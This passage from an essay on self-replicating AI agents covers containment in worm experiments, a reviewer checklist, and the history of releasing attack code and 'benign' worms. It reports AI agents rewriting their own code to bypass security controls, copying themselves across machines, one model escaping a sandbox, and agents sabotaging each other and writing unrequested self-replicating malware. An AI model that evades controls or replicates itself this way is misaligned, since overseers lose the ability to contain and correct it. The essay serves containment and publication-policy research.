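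In practice, spread slows as targets run out. Once half of the vulnerable machines have a copy, about half of the attempts to find a new machine are wasted. Slammer infected roughly 75,000 computers. At a constant 8.5 seconds per doubling, it would have done so in under two and a half minutes, but it took about ten minutes to reach 90% of the vulnerable machines, partly because its own traffic clogged the network. The formula is therefore most useful for the first few doublings, which are the ones that matter to a laboratory that has just lost control of a copy.

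Guan and colleagues found that the Toronto worm spread roughly linearly at first, rather than doubling, and then slowed as the remaining machines proved harder to take. It reached half of the network in about five days, or around three machines a day. Each target required hundreds of calls to the language model, which the researchers say gives defenders more time to respond than they had with earlier worms. They expect this advantage to shrink as models and hardware improve.

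The researchers' timings may be somewhat fast. In the main trials, the agents sent their model requests to a shared pool of processors that the researchers ran so that several trials could run at once. An attacker who began with a single suitable machine might have had to wait longer for the model's replies. In a separate test, copies set up their own model on a captured machine in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

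Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy. Air and colleagues compare this with the security firm Mandiant's finding that organisations take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. How alarming this comparison is depends on how many attempts succeed. A worm that doubled every hour would run out of targets well before ten days, while one that doubled every three days would have made about ten copies by then. Palisade's agents failed in most of their attempts, and the chain on rented machines grew by only one copy at a time.

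### Test practice in Toronto and at Palisade

The Toronto researchers did not instruct their worm to change its own code, but it did so several times after failing to break into a machine or copy itself. Some of the changes bypassed local security controls inside the test network. If the code had included a safety check, the agent might have removed it in the same way, as an obstacle to its task. Xerox's worm probably went wrong because a copy changed by accident. An AI agent can also change its copies while solving a problem, so a promise about what the original code will do is even less reliable.

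Guan and colleagues concluded that "containment enforcement must reside in a privilege domain the agent cannot reach". Every computer the worm could attack was a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a physical one. The containment controls were on the physical computers, where taking over a virtual machine gave the worm no authority.

The researchers used four layers of control. The first blocked traffic leaving the virtual machines unless the researchers had specifically allowed it. The second supplied stored copies of software packages, so that the agent appeared to have internet access when it had none. The third cut off the laboratory's own servers from the outside, and the fourth kept the agent from starting by accident outside the test environment. Automatic monitors checked that the rules were still in force and restored them if anything disturbed them.

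The researchers did not accept the worm's own logs as proof that it had spread, because a copy that can rewrite itself can also change what it records. They used separate programs to check each machine for signs of a break-in and for running copies, and their published results include only what both the logs and these checks support. This makes their figures more credible and safer to rely on, since a researcher who trusts the agent's logs could easily miss a copy.

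Palisade ran most of its tests in containers on a single server, joined by a private network. The network separated the test from other machines but left the agents with access to the public internet. Air and colleagues report that in some successful runs the agent downloaded the model's weights from the public site Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine it was running on, though nobody had suggested this. The downloads did no harm, but Toronto's arrangement ruled out this kind of unplanned outside contact.

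Palisade ran its chain across rented machines outside the laboratory. The researchers did not intervene until the third hop was complete. They then ended the experiment, while the last copy was fully operational and, by their account, able to attack further targets. The prompt specified the machine to attack, which Air and colleagues say was meant "to scope the experiment to designated targets".

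A prompt instructs the agent but puts no barrier around it, so it would not count as containment by the Toronto team's standard. The danger was probably small anyway, since the researchers had rented every machine in the chain and few other machines on the internet had the hardware a copy needed. Connecting the rented machines by private links and blocking other outgoing traffic would still probably have made the test safer without making it less convincing.

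The case for stricter practice gets stronger as models improve. Air and colleagues cite an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited real vulnerabilities and escaped from a sandbox, an enclosed environment for running untrusted software. The model did not copy its weights or replicate. Guan and colleagues judge that their precautions were sufficient for their own experiment but expect later experiments to need additional layers. The main evidence that the precautions were sufficient is that nothing got out, which could also happen in a laboratory with weaker precautions and good luck.

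Toronto's approach is expensive, and a lone programmer can't do all of it. The team had 30 graphics processors, built a test facility because no existing one met its needs, and worked out new procedures with the university's research and security offices and with Canadian authorities. The same principle can be applied more cheaply to an agent that spreads by renting servers, because there the boundary is an account. A separate account with a spending limit that the hosting company enforces and the agent cannot raise would provide much of the containment.

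### What a reviewer should ask for

Guan and colleagues recommend that independent reviewers assess containment separately from the scientific results, against minimum requirements for network isolation, monitoring and kill switches. Separating the two makes sense because a referee who is deciding whether a finding is new may have no expertise in isolating networks. Timing matters too. By the time a paper reaches a journal or conference, the tests are over, so somebody needs to review the containment plan before the first run. A reviewer who comes in later, when the author wants to publish, can at least ask for the record:

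- What stood between the copies and everyone else's computers, and who controlled it? Counters, expiry dates and instructions in a prompt are useful additions, but a reviewer shouldn't accept them as the boundary.
- How many copies started, how many stopped, and how does the author know? The count should come from something other than the agents' own reports. It should include saved copies, such as the ones Palisade kept to restart from.
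- Did anyone try the emergency stop while copies were running, and how long did it take? If a copy can reproduce in half an hour, a stop that depends on someone arriving in the morning is too slow. The test should include a copy that is malfunctioning, because that is what Xerox's researchers faced.
- Who was watching, and how would they have warned other people if the network had failed? In 1988 the warning had to travel over the same network that the worm was clogging. A list of telephone numbers would have helped.
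- Did everyone whose machines, accounts or files were involved agree to the test? An administrator's permission may not be enough if other people use the system.
- What happened that the author didn't expect? The Toronto team's report that its agent had rewritten its own code is more useful to the next laboratory than a statement that everything went to plan.

If an author can't answer the first two questions, nobody knows whether the test is over, and it is too early to discuss a release. Good answers to all six would show that the author ran the test responsibly, but the code could still be unsafe to publish, because people who download it will run it with whatever containment they have, and some will have none.

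## Weighing publication: what released attack code has done

People argued about publishing attack code long before AI agents existed. Supporters say that defenders can use published code to test their machines and write software that recognises the attack, and that outsiders can use it to check the author's claims. They also argue that skilled attackers will build their own version anyway, so secrecy mainly handicaps everyone else. Opponents worry more about people who could not have written the code themselves, because publication helps them most. They add that published code does the most damage when no patch exists for the weakness it uses.

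These are partly predictions about what happens after a release. They can be checked against the record of several worms whose code has become public since 1988, though nobody ran any of these cases as an experiment.

### The Morris worm's code

The Morris worm spread mainly in compiled form, so researchers had to decompile it into readable source code to understand it. Groups at MIT and Berkeley finished on the morning of 4 November 1988, two days after the outbreak. On 8 November the National Computer Security Center, part of the US National Security Agency, held a meeting of researchers and officials. According to *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988), those present decided not to release their decompiled code to the public because they thought the worm used too many little-known techniques and would give other attackers a framework for a new worm.

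The centre also asked Purdue University, where Spafford worked, to remove its data on the worm from a file that outsiders could reach. Purdue agreed, although it did not think the data was harmful, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Purdue Agrees to Withhold Details of ‘Virus’ Program*. Spafford told the paper that hundreds of copies of the worm were already in circulation and that trying to control the information was "a losing battle". He also thought that people running affected computers had a fair claim to see the code, because they wanted to be sure it had done no hidden damage and that they had closed every security hole.

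He turned out to be right about secrecy. By 8 December he knew of at least eleven decompiled versions, and he was sure that at least ten times as many were finished or in progress. He called the agreement well-intended but only a delaying tactic.

The official record suggests that officials objected much more to usable code than to explanation. The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) list eleven recommendations, including a coordination centre and an emergency telephone service, and none of them concerns withholding code. The same document includes an MIT analysis that goes through the worm routine by routine. Spafford's report similarly described in detail how the worm worked but left out source code that someone could turn into a new worm without considerable effort.

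Delay may have been enough, because Berkeley had already published fixes for the flaws and each week gave more sites time to install them. Network monitors recorded the last infection attempt in early December. Spafford's 1991 account of the incident mentions no second worm built from the decompiled code. The patches, the restraint or the small number of people who would have wanted to build one could explain this, but the record doesn't show how much each contributed. Spafford favored openness. He argued that reducing the number of people with detailed knowledge would not stop a determined attacker and would only leave fewer people able to fight the attack.

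### Slammer's twenty minutes

David Litchfield, a British security researcher, followed a disclosure procedure that most of his profession would still accept. In May 2002 he found a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software, reported it, and waited until Microsoft issued a patch in July. With Microsoft's agreement, he spoke about the flaw at the Black Hat security conference in August, where he demonstrated and published a proof of concept. He warned the audience that it could be used in the next big worm. The Slammer worm appeared on 25 January 2003, and its author had used Litchfield's code as a template.

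Litchfield changed his mind several times in the next eleven days. He told the Washington Post, "I will probably no longer publish such code," a quotation that Smith (2003) copied to the security mailing list Bugtraq. Litchfield (2003) replied there the same day, saying he was undecided and did not want to feel he had contributed to someone's death if a future worm disabled emergency telephone lines. A day later he was leaning towards deciding case by case, after a grace period, according to *Slammer Worm Raises Bigger Security Questions* (Fisher, 2003). By 5 February he had decided to keep publishing, and Leyden (2003) printed his reasons in *Slammer*.

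Litchfield estimated that his code had saved the worm's author about 20 minutes. If so, publishing it gave the author almost no help. Litchfield knew the code better than anyone, but he had an obvious interest in giving a low figure. The technical evidence supports him, since his program opened a remote connection but could not spread, so whoever wrote Slammer had to understand the method and write the rest. But he also said that another exploit circulating at the time was an exact copy of his, which suggests that at least one other person found it easier to copy his code than to write their own.

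His best argument for publishing was that a patch reveals the flaw it fixes. Someone with the right skills can compare the old program with the new one, find the difference within minutes and write an attack soon after. Thousands of people could do this, he wrote, so withholding his own code would mostly have kept it from the people who make scanners and intrusion detectors. Seven people also told him that a proof of concept had helped them get a bigger security budget.

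More than 100 people had replied to Litchfield's post by 30 January, and all of them asked him to continue. One was Jason Coombs, who wrote in *Response to David Litchfield on Responsible Disclosure and Infosec Research* (2003) that the public gets little or no security benefit from obscurity. But readers of a vulnerability mailing list are a poor sample of the people Slammer affected. The list probably didn't include the emergency operators in Washington state who had to fall back on pen and paper.

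The benefit to defenders is the weakest part of the case for publication. Litchfield had published the code to show that people should patch "at all costs". In *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer* (2010), he guessed from his own security tests that nine in ten SQL Servers were unpatched before the worm and only one in ten immediately afterwards. On those figures, six months of public exploit code led very few owners to patch, and the worm led most of the others to do so. In 2003 he had asked for data on why people did or did not patch, which would have been more useful than 100 letters of support.

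### Mirai in other people's hands

Mirai was a worm-like program that took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers, mostly by trying factory-set passwords. The hijacked devices formed a botnet, a network that its operator could order to flood a target with traffic. Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016 and infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. On 30 September, after two record-size attacks, someone posted its source code on a hacking forum.

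*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) covers seven months of the botnet's activity. The researchers collected 1,028 distinct Mirai programs, of which 24 were known from before the code's release. The later programs contained 48 new sets of usernames and passwords. The researchers traced the control servers to 33 groups that shared no infrastructure and counted 15,194 attacks between late September 2016 and the end of February 2017.

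Three weeks after the release, one of these groups attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. By the researchers' rough measure, this botnet grew slightly larger than the original, yet its programs showed no sign of development over time. Another group added new passwords rapidly but ranked only 19th of the 33 in size. The operators of the biggest botnet apparently had little need to improve the code, as opponents of publication would predict. Antonakakis and colleagues could not prove that each group had a different operator.

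The total harm from the release is harder to estimate. Most of the traps that collected samples started running only in November, so the jump from 24 programs to 1,028 is partly due to more searching. The original botnet had already reached 200,000 to 300,000 devices before anyone else had the source code. After the release, the number of hijacked devices peaked at about 600,000 in late November, when a variant began exploiting a weakness in home routers, and then fell to about 100,000 by February. The evidence that the release multiplied the number of operators is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it multiplied the number of devices. Some operators attacked one another's control servers.

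The published source code helped defenders somewhat. Antonakakis and colleagues based their measurements on it and used text from it to recognise new samples. But the internet company Akamai had already worked out from captured programs how Mirai received its commands. The larger difficulty was that knowing about the weakness did not fix it, because thousands of people owned cameras with bad passwords and no automatic updates. Deutsche Telekom, which could update its customers' routers remotely, dealt with the router variant quickly.

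SecurityWeek reported that Mirai variants kept multiplying after police caught the developer. *Tracking Mirai variants* (2018) set out methods for classifying the programs that other people had derived from Mirai's code.

### Shai-Hulud as a contest entry

Shai-Hulud spreads through packages of ready-made code that programmers download for use in their own software. It first appeared in September 2025, in attacks on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. In 2026 the criminal group TeamPCP used it in a series of attacks on open-source projects. Security companies studied the compiled programs closely, but the source code remained unknown until May, as Security Boulevard's *TeamPCP Takes Cover by Releasing Source Code on GitHub, Spurs Copycats* (2026) recounts.

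That month several copies of the source appeared briefly on GitHub. SecurityWeek reported that TeamPCP and the criminal forum BreachForums announced the release and invited others to use the code in a competition. Within about a week, the security company OX Security found four malicious npm packages, one of which contained a modified Shai-Hulud. Paganini (2026), in *Shai-Hulud worm copycats emerge after source code leak*, dates the first copycats to only a few days after the release, so GitHub removed the code too late to prevent them.

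TeamPCP's likely motives are a reason not to take openness at face value. SecurityWeek noted in another report that the release made attacks of this kind easier for others and let the group hide its own attacks among theirs. The release also helped defenders. Analysts at the security company Datadog found that building the same source twice produced different programs, so a signature based on one captured sample might miss the next. But security companies would have learned the same thing from a copy sent to them privately.

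There is little early evidence of harm, with only one actor and four packages involved. The "sustained and significant spike" that one analyst expected was a forecast. The case does show how little time there is to reconsider after a public release.

### Attempts to measure the effect

None of these histories can show how many attacks would have happened without the release. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş came closer in *Before We Knew It* (2012), a study of attack records from millions of computers. For 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before the public knew about them, they found that the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times after disclosure. Disclosure included the announcement and the patch as well as any published code, so the share of the increase due to the code is unknown. The sample is also small and unusual, since attackers had already chosen to use these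 flaws.

In 2020 Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, compiled a list of 129 open-source attack tools and searched malware samples and published reports for signs of them. He found that attackers at every level used them, from petty criminals to groups working for governments. Tools that took more understanding to use were less popular, even when they were powerful. This is good evidence that attackers use what researchers publish, but it can't show what they would have done without it, because a government group that uses a free tool may be saving its own for later.

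A better study would compare similar vulnerabilities with and without public attack code. This is difficult because people tend to write code for the flaws that are easiest and most rewarding to exploit, which attackers would favour anyway. Nobody has comparable data for AI worms. The nearest substitute is probably the expert survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which collected opinions.

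### Who gains from a release

Litchfield's 20 minutes and Mirai's success in other hands are consistent because they concern different people. The framework in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains both. A release helps attackers only if they could not have got the knowledge by other means and are able to use it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the work but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone".

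Marginal uplift is therefore a sum over groups of people, and an average or a single example can be very misleading. For each group, the number of additional capable attackers is

*number of people × (chance of success with the release − chance without it)*.

The figures below are invented to show how the sum works.

| Group | People | Chance without release | Chance with release | Additional capable attackers |
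|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10 | 90% | 95% | 0.5 |
| Competent programmers | 1,000 | 1% | 20% | 190 |
| People who can't run the code | 100,000 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

An author who asks only whether experts need the code will conclude that it is harmless. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise criticize arguments that point to governments with their own researchers, because these arguments leave out the many attackers with less talent and computing power.

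Different parts of a release also help different people. A new idea is most useful to strong researchers who nearly found it themselves. Experts can often rebuild code from a good description, so working code is most useful to weaker researchers. Model weights help people who can't afford the training. Attack code that takes almost no skill to run helps even what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "script kiddie", a novice who uses other people's programs.

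If an AI agent could help even 1% of the people in the table's bottom row run the published code, the release would add 1,000 capable attackers, far more than the other rows combined. But the same agent might help some of those people write the program from scratch, in which case less of the harm would be due to the release. Which effect is larger depends on how much harder it is for an agent to write the code than to run it. That difference may be trivial for a short script but is probably large for a framework like the Toronto worm's.

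### When there is no patch

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote during an argument over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. Both OpenAI and its critics borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its approach "responsible disclosure", and the critics said that secrecy never works and that defenders need to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that both sides' conclusions relied on special features of software.

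Someone who learns of an ordinary software flaw can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates easily deliver it to many machines. An attacker may well discover the same flaw independently, since people find new flaws all the time. Under those conditions, disclosure tends to favour defenders, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare a fix, though people disagree about how much time that should be.

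Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed that someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. He said the only simple and fully effective remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Uranium enrichment research is a starker case, because a centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb without helping anyone defend against one.

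Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason was that AI would exploit social habits. For example, criminals had recently faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and nobody can patch people's tendency to trust a familiar voice. That reason doesn't apply well to self-propagating agents, which mostly attack computers.

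The framework still supports caution, because patching one weakness does not stop an agent that can look for another. Guan and colleagues recommend faster patching, dividing networks and checking identity at every step. These measures are slow and expensive to adopt across thousands of organisations, so the problem resembles the master-key case more than the SQL Server one. Organisations can also start on all of these measures without seeing any of the worm's code.

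Access to the code would help most with detection, since people building a detector need something to test it on. Even then the benefit is limited, because a detector that catches this worm perfectly might miss the next one. Guan and colleagues say that their prototype leaves consistent traces on a network, but that these come from the way they built it and a later attacker could avoid them.

A stronger reason for giving somebody access is that claims need to be checked. The disputes over how much the Anthropic and Palisade experiments showed were about their set-ups, and outsiders can settle such questions much faster if they have the code. But a few competent reviewers would be enough to do this checking.

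Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis is also limited because it is theoretical, leaves out the general benefits of open science, and deals mainly with deliberate misuse. An appendix extends it to accidents, such as the Morris worm, and self-copying code needs both analyses. The advice differs for accidents because the author can repair the technology itself before publishing, whereas the people under attack have to provide the defence against deliberate misuse.

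### Twenty groups and one decision

An author may weigh all this carefully and still be wrong. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem they called the unilateralist's curse. When many people face the same decision and any one of them can act alone, the person who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the benefits, even if everyone means well.

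Suppose that 20 groups have each built similar code that would do more harm than good if published. Each group has an independent 5% chance of misjudging this and releasing it. The chance that a given group holds back is 0.95, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance that at least one releases the code is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or about 64%.

Each group in this example is right 95% of the time, but at least one will probably still release the code. Reducing the overall risk to 5% would require each group to cut its chance of error to about 0.26%. The same calculation applies to the 1988 agreement. If each of eleven holders had a 5% chance of releasing the code, the chance of at least one release would be 43%. With 110 holders, it would be over 99%.

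The result may somewhat overstate the risk because it assumes that groups judge independently. Groups that read the same papers and talk to one another will often make the same mistakes, and if their judgements always matched, the risk would stay at 5%. Real groups are somewhere between full independence and full agreement. The calculation also assumes that the release is harmful. If it is beneficial, the same mechanism makes it very likely that someone will publish, which is not a problem.

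Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's remedy is for each person to give weight to what the others think, and to be reluctant to act alone when they hold back. For an author, that means finding out whether other groups have similar code and why they haven't published it. Their silence is evidence against publishing, though they may just still be writing the paper. Litchfield, to his credit, did consult other people, but nearly everyone who answered already shared his assumptions. An author would learn more by asking the people who would have to clean up after an outbreak.

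### "Somebody will build it anyway"

The usual reply is that withholding code is pointless when others can rebuild it. This is partly right, because an attacker who would have made the same discovery alone gains little from a release. Shevlane and Dafoe count this in favour of publishing.

Under one proposed norm, authors can't justify a release by arguing that another researcher will soon publish the same thing, or that the release adds only a little to existing literature. They should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is convincing for future publications, because if 20 groups each expect another to publish and so publish themselves, they make the prediction true. The norm goes too far for material that is already free to download, because withholding another copy would be a sacrifice that protects nobody.

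Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding back the original was futile. They showed that two capable students could rebuild the model, but by publishing it they also gave it to everyone who couldn't, usually a much larger group.

Researchers who believe that hostile groups are close to matching their work can still withhold their code. Guan and colleagues thought that similar research was probably under way elsewhere, including among criminals and state hackers, and concluded that hiding their findings would be unethical, but they declined to release the worm publicly. This is consistent because, if attackers are already building such a worm, defenders urgently need the warning, while those attackers have the least need for the published code.

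The argument from rebuilding has become stronger as AI models have improved. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes a test, published by Anthropic in August 2026, in which Claude agents wrote self-replicating malware that nobody had asked for. The researchers asked three copies of the same model to translate one shared program, each into a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. Over four hours, the agents came to believe the others were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

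Agents built on Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of their runs, often after first locking the others out, while those built on some older models more often won by force or never settled the conflict. These runs matter for publication because the agents wrote self-replicating code as a by-product of an office task. If agents can do this, an author can't assume that withholding a simple self-copying program will stop others from getting one for long.

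Withholding may still be useful for more capable systems. The Claude agents were fighting over a project they had all been given access to, which is much easier than entering an unfamiliar network and surviving there for a week, as the Toronto worm did. An author who says that anyone could rebuild a program should be able to say how long it took to build, how much skill it needed and which parts were not already public. If it took several specialists a year, releasing it would save other people far more than the 20 minutes Litchfield cited.

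## Claims that a self-spreading program is beneficial

Some authors concede that the program copies itself but defend its release on the grounds that it patches the machines it reaches or removes something worse. People have argued about benign worms and viruses since the 1980s, and several have released one.

### Cohen's case for benevolent viruses

Fred Cohen, whose early virus experiments led administrators to ban further tests, became the best-known advocate of useful viruses. His first example was a virus that compressed each program it infected to save disk space. In 1991 he proposed "maintenance viruses" that would do chores for system administrators, such as deleting old files and checking for errors. *Computer Virus* (Zandi, 2014) quotes him as saying, "I don't think we can afford to ignore the implications."

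In Alive's *Interview with Fred Cohen*, Cohen said that maintenance viruses do only what people would otherwise do by hand, and save work by distributing themselves. Dibbell's *Viruses Are Good for You* (1995) describes one of Cohen's experiments, in which programs that deleted unwanted files randomly varied their search methods and the least wasteful methods survived. According to IT World Canada's *Viruses*, Cohen also thought that mobile programs could copy themselves into the idle capacity of many computers and work together on very large problems.

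Cohen told Alive that the organisers of a computing conference had censored his paper on benevolent viruses, and that it was "patently ridiculous" to call publishing such research unethical. He compared it to publishing useful applications of nuclear physics. The comparison is a good defence of publishing results and arguments, but a weaker defence of releasing working code, because nuclear physicists don't always release theirs. He also said that good and bad are relative, and that even a very malicious virus might seem beneficial if someone used it against an enemy. That is true, but it is a problem for anyone who defends a release by its purpose, because the owner of the machine may not share that purpose.

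### Bontchev's twelve objections

Vesselin Bontchev, a virus researcher then at the University of Hamburg, asked the members of an online forum why they disliked the idea. He sorted their answers into twelve objections in a paper of 1994, *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*

Six of the objections are technical:

- The author can't control where the program goes, and it may reach systems that did not exist when the author tested it.
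- Antivirus software can't reliably tell a good virus from a bad one. A false alarm costs as much as a real infection, because people spend the same time searching.
- The copies use up storage, memory and computing time.
- An author who finds a bug has no easy way to recall or correct the copies.
- The program may break other software.
- An ordinary program could do the same job without the risks of self-copying.

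Asking for permission before each infection doesn't fully solve the control problem. Bontchev imagines a hospital computer that must run an urgent program for a patient but first stops to ask whether a virus may infect that program. If nobody is there to answer, the patient could die.

Four more objections are ethical or legal. Changing other people's data without authorisation is widely considered wrong and is often illegal. The owner can also lose technical support. Bontchev had helped a lawyer with poor sight who relied on text-enlarging software. When a fairly harmless virus infected the system, the software's maker refused all support until the lawyer removed the virus and reinstalled the product. An attacker could also add something destructive to a good virus, and people who write malicious viruses could use the idea as cover. Some were already quoting Cohen for that purpose.

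The last two objections are psychological. Users lose the feeling that they control their machines, and most people will reject anything called a virus. Bontchev treated both mainly as misunderstandings to work around. This seems to dismiss the first objection too quickly, since a person who finds an uninvited program on a computer really has lost some control over it.

He then tested four attempted or proposed beneficial viruses against the objections, and all four failed. The clearest failure was a virus by Mark Ludwig, who wrote books on virus writing. It encrypted disks to protect their owners' privacy, which is useful, but the program was only practical to use with its automatic spreading turned off. People who got it by infection also didn't receive the instructions.

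Cohen's maintenance virus entered a machine only if the administrator had left a particular file there as an invitation, and copies that did too little work shut down. Bontchev objected that each machine could already run a scheduled clean-up, so the copying only added load. The program also did nothing to prove its identity, and an attacker could easily remove the check for an invitation. Moorer's *The Case for Beneficial Computer Viruses and Worms* reports a 1999 interview with a student in which Cohen responded to part of this criticism, saying that his maintenance viruses had used few resources and saved a great deal of human effort. But a scheduled clean-up saves the same effort, so his reply doesn't answer Bontchev's main point.

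### Conditions for an acceptable program

Bontchev did not rule out every self-spreading program. He thought authors should start with a useful program and add self-copying only if it helped, rather than take a virus and add something useful, as they had been doing.

In the scheme he proposed, the default is not to install. A company announces a program and signs the announcement cryptographically, so that anyone can check where it came from. An administrator who wants the program publishes a signed invitation naming it and the machine it may enter. A repository sends a copy, and the copy and the machine verify each other before anything runs. The program must also:

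- be self-contained and leave other software alone;
- use negligible resources compared with its benefit;
- obey signed orders to update or stop;
- give the owner a full account of what it has done;
- do a job that self-copying does better than the alternatives.

His best example was an antivirus package on a company network. When a computer logs in, the package checks which version it has and offers a newer one if necessary. The user can refuse, but then can't use the network. The package copies parts of itself to other machines, so it counts as a virus under Cohen's very broad definition. WeLiveSecurity's *The Good Virus* (2011) remarks that antivirus updating came to work largely this way.

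Much of the disagreement was therefore about the definition of "virus". Bontchev points out that Cohen's definition even covers a compiler (a program that translates source code) when it translates its own source. Beneficial viruses obviously exist under that definition, but they have little in common with the viruses people feared.

Moorer complained that with so many constraints it would be easier to download the program and run it. That is right for most jobs, but not when the copying itself is the purpose. Tom Ray, an ecologist, bred self-copying programs on a computer to study evolution. Dibbell explains that Ray first considered letting them run directly on the machine, but thought the risk of an accidental escape too great. Ray instead built a simulated computer with its own instructions, so that an escaped program could not run anywhere else. In 1994 he proposed extending the simulation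 across thousands of volunteers' machines. If a useful program evolved there, people would remove its ability to copy itself before using it.

### Schneier and the Microsoft paper

The security writer Bruce Schneier made a more sweeping objection in 2003 and repeated it in *Benevolent Worms* (2008). He argued that good software distribution lets people choose what they want, adapts the installation to each machine, makes it easy to stop or undo, and keeps clear records. A successful worm is small, runs without consent, and continues until someone halts it. Changes that make a program a more successful worm make it a worse way to distribute software, and vice versa. He concluded that viral spreading is "inherently bad" whatever the program carries.

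The argument works very well against worms that break in, but not against Bontchev's invited program. That program could meet all four of Schneier's requirements, though only by giving up most of the features that define a worm.

Schneier returned to the subject because of a New Scientist story, *Friendly worms could spread software fixes* (Simonite, 2008), which reported that Microsoft researchers hoped to distribute patches through "information epidemics". He called this a stupid idea. The research itself was much more modest. *Sampling Strategies for Epidemic-Style Information Dissemination*, by Vojnović, Gupta and colleagues, studied how a program should choose which machines to contact so that information reaches a given share of them with the fewest attempts. In a note on the paper, Microsoft describes the work as basic research, with no current plans to use it in products.

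Several of Schneier's readers told him that he had misread the work. David Harley, a malware researcher skeptical of benign worms, agreed that the press had exaggerated. In *Less Worms than Leeches*, Harley (2008) described the paper as several levels of abstraction away from a self-distributing patch, and said nobody had yet found a task that required a worm. Sharing updates between computers, the harmless part of the idea, has since become ordinary. Windows 10, released in 2015, can fetch pieces of an update from other people's computers, but Microsoft's signature and the owner's settings still control what it installs.

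A few people challenged the importance of consent. One of Schneier's readers compared a vulnerable server on a public network to a fire that its owner won't let the fire brigade put out. The comparison is partly sound, because an infected machine harms other people. But a fire brigade is trained, legally authorized and accountable for its mistakes, while a stranger who releases a worm is none of these. InternetNews' *It is Time for Some 'Friendly' Worms* came closer to meeting this objection by proposing that an industry group, including government agencies and privacy advocates, discuss "fixer" worms and draft laws for them.

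James Turner, an analyst interviewed in Espiner's *Microsoft slammed for 'stupid' friendly-worm idea*, suggested asking home users in advance whether Microsoft could patch their machines "on the fly". This is automatic updating, which doesn't require a worm.

### Code Green, CRclean and Welchia

The Code Red worm and its successor infected hundreds of thousands of web servers in the summer of 2001. On 1 September, someone posted the source code of a counter-worm, Code Green, to Bugtraq. Code Green's author, Herbert HexXer, refused responsibility for any damage and told readers to understand the code before "beginning to play with it", according to LinuxSecurity's *Automatic Patching*. Markus Kern posted another counter-worm, CRclean, but deliberately broke the code before posting it.

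The two authors had much the same purpose but made different choices about release. HexXer's disclaimer may have affected who would be blamed, but it didn't stop the code from running. Kern's change let others study the idea, but anyone who wanted to use the code had to repair it first. That would probably have delayed a competent programmer but not stopped one. Neither program seems to have spread widely.

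Welchia, also called Nachi, appeared in August 2003, a week after the Blaster worm, and spread to Windows computers through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. Espiner puts the number of victims at over 500,000, including British police systems. Oliver Friedrichs of Symantec said at the time that the program was "still attacking people over the Internet".

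The damage came mostly from the way Welchia searched for machines. Weaver and Ellis (2006) explain in *White Worms Don't Work* that Blaster looked for targets fairly slowly, while Welchia flooded local networks with test messages. Welchia disrupted the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps. Its author had programmed it to remove itself once a computer's clock reached 2004. That may have shortened the clean-up, but it did not help in August, when the networks were failing.

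Welchia may not have been benign. Weaver and Ellis say it also opened a backdoor, a hidden way for someone to get in later. Patching a machine is poor evidence of good intentions because, as they note, ordinary attackers routinely patch the machines they capture to keep rivals out.

### Racing a worm that has already started

Even a counter-worm that caused no damage would have to catch up with its target. Weaver and Ellis simulated two equally fast worms among 300,000 vulnerable machines, releasing the counter-worm when the malicious one had reached 30 of them (0.01%). In the median run, the counter-worm protected less than 3% of the machines.

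A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. If both programs multiply at the same rate, the ratio between them stays at about 30 to 1. When no vulnerable machines are left, the counter-worm has roughly

1 ÷ (30 + 1) ≈ 3.2%

of them. Even with a simultaneous start it would get only half. A faster counter-worm could do better, but Weaver and Ellis assume that malicious authors can copy any improvement.

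Another problem is that if the counter-worm is released automatically to save time, false alarms will release it too. The best detectors of that period gave slightly more than one false alarm a day.

Weaver and Ellis recommend patch management instead, in which each computer runs a small program that accepts updates from its administrator. Patch management is faster than a worm because it doesn't have to search for machines, and it reaches only the computers on the administrator's list. They concede that it can't reliably rescue a computer that an attacker already controls, but neither can a counter-worm. Their proposal also doesn't help machines that nobody manages.

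### Vigilantes on home devices

Nobody manages most home routers and cameras, so they are the best case for a benign worm. Three programs put it to the test.

Linux.Wifatch, which Symantec described in 2015, got into home routers and similar devices mostly through weak passwords. It removed other malicious software, closed the service it had used to get in, and left a message telling the owner to change the password and update the device. Symantec estimated that it was on tens of thousands of devices and saw no sign that anyone had used it for an attack. Its anonymous developers, who called themselves the White Team, published source code that October. They also told owners not to trust the White Team and to secure their own devices.

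Publishing Wifatch's source code let outsiders check its developers' account of what it did, which is a benefit when a program is already on people's machines. But outsiders could not tell from the code who held the keys for sending new commands, or what those people would do next.

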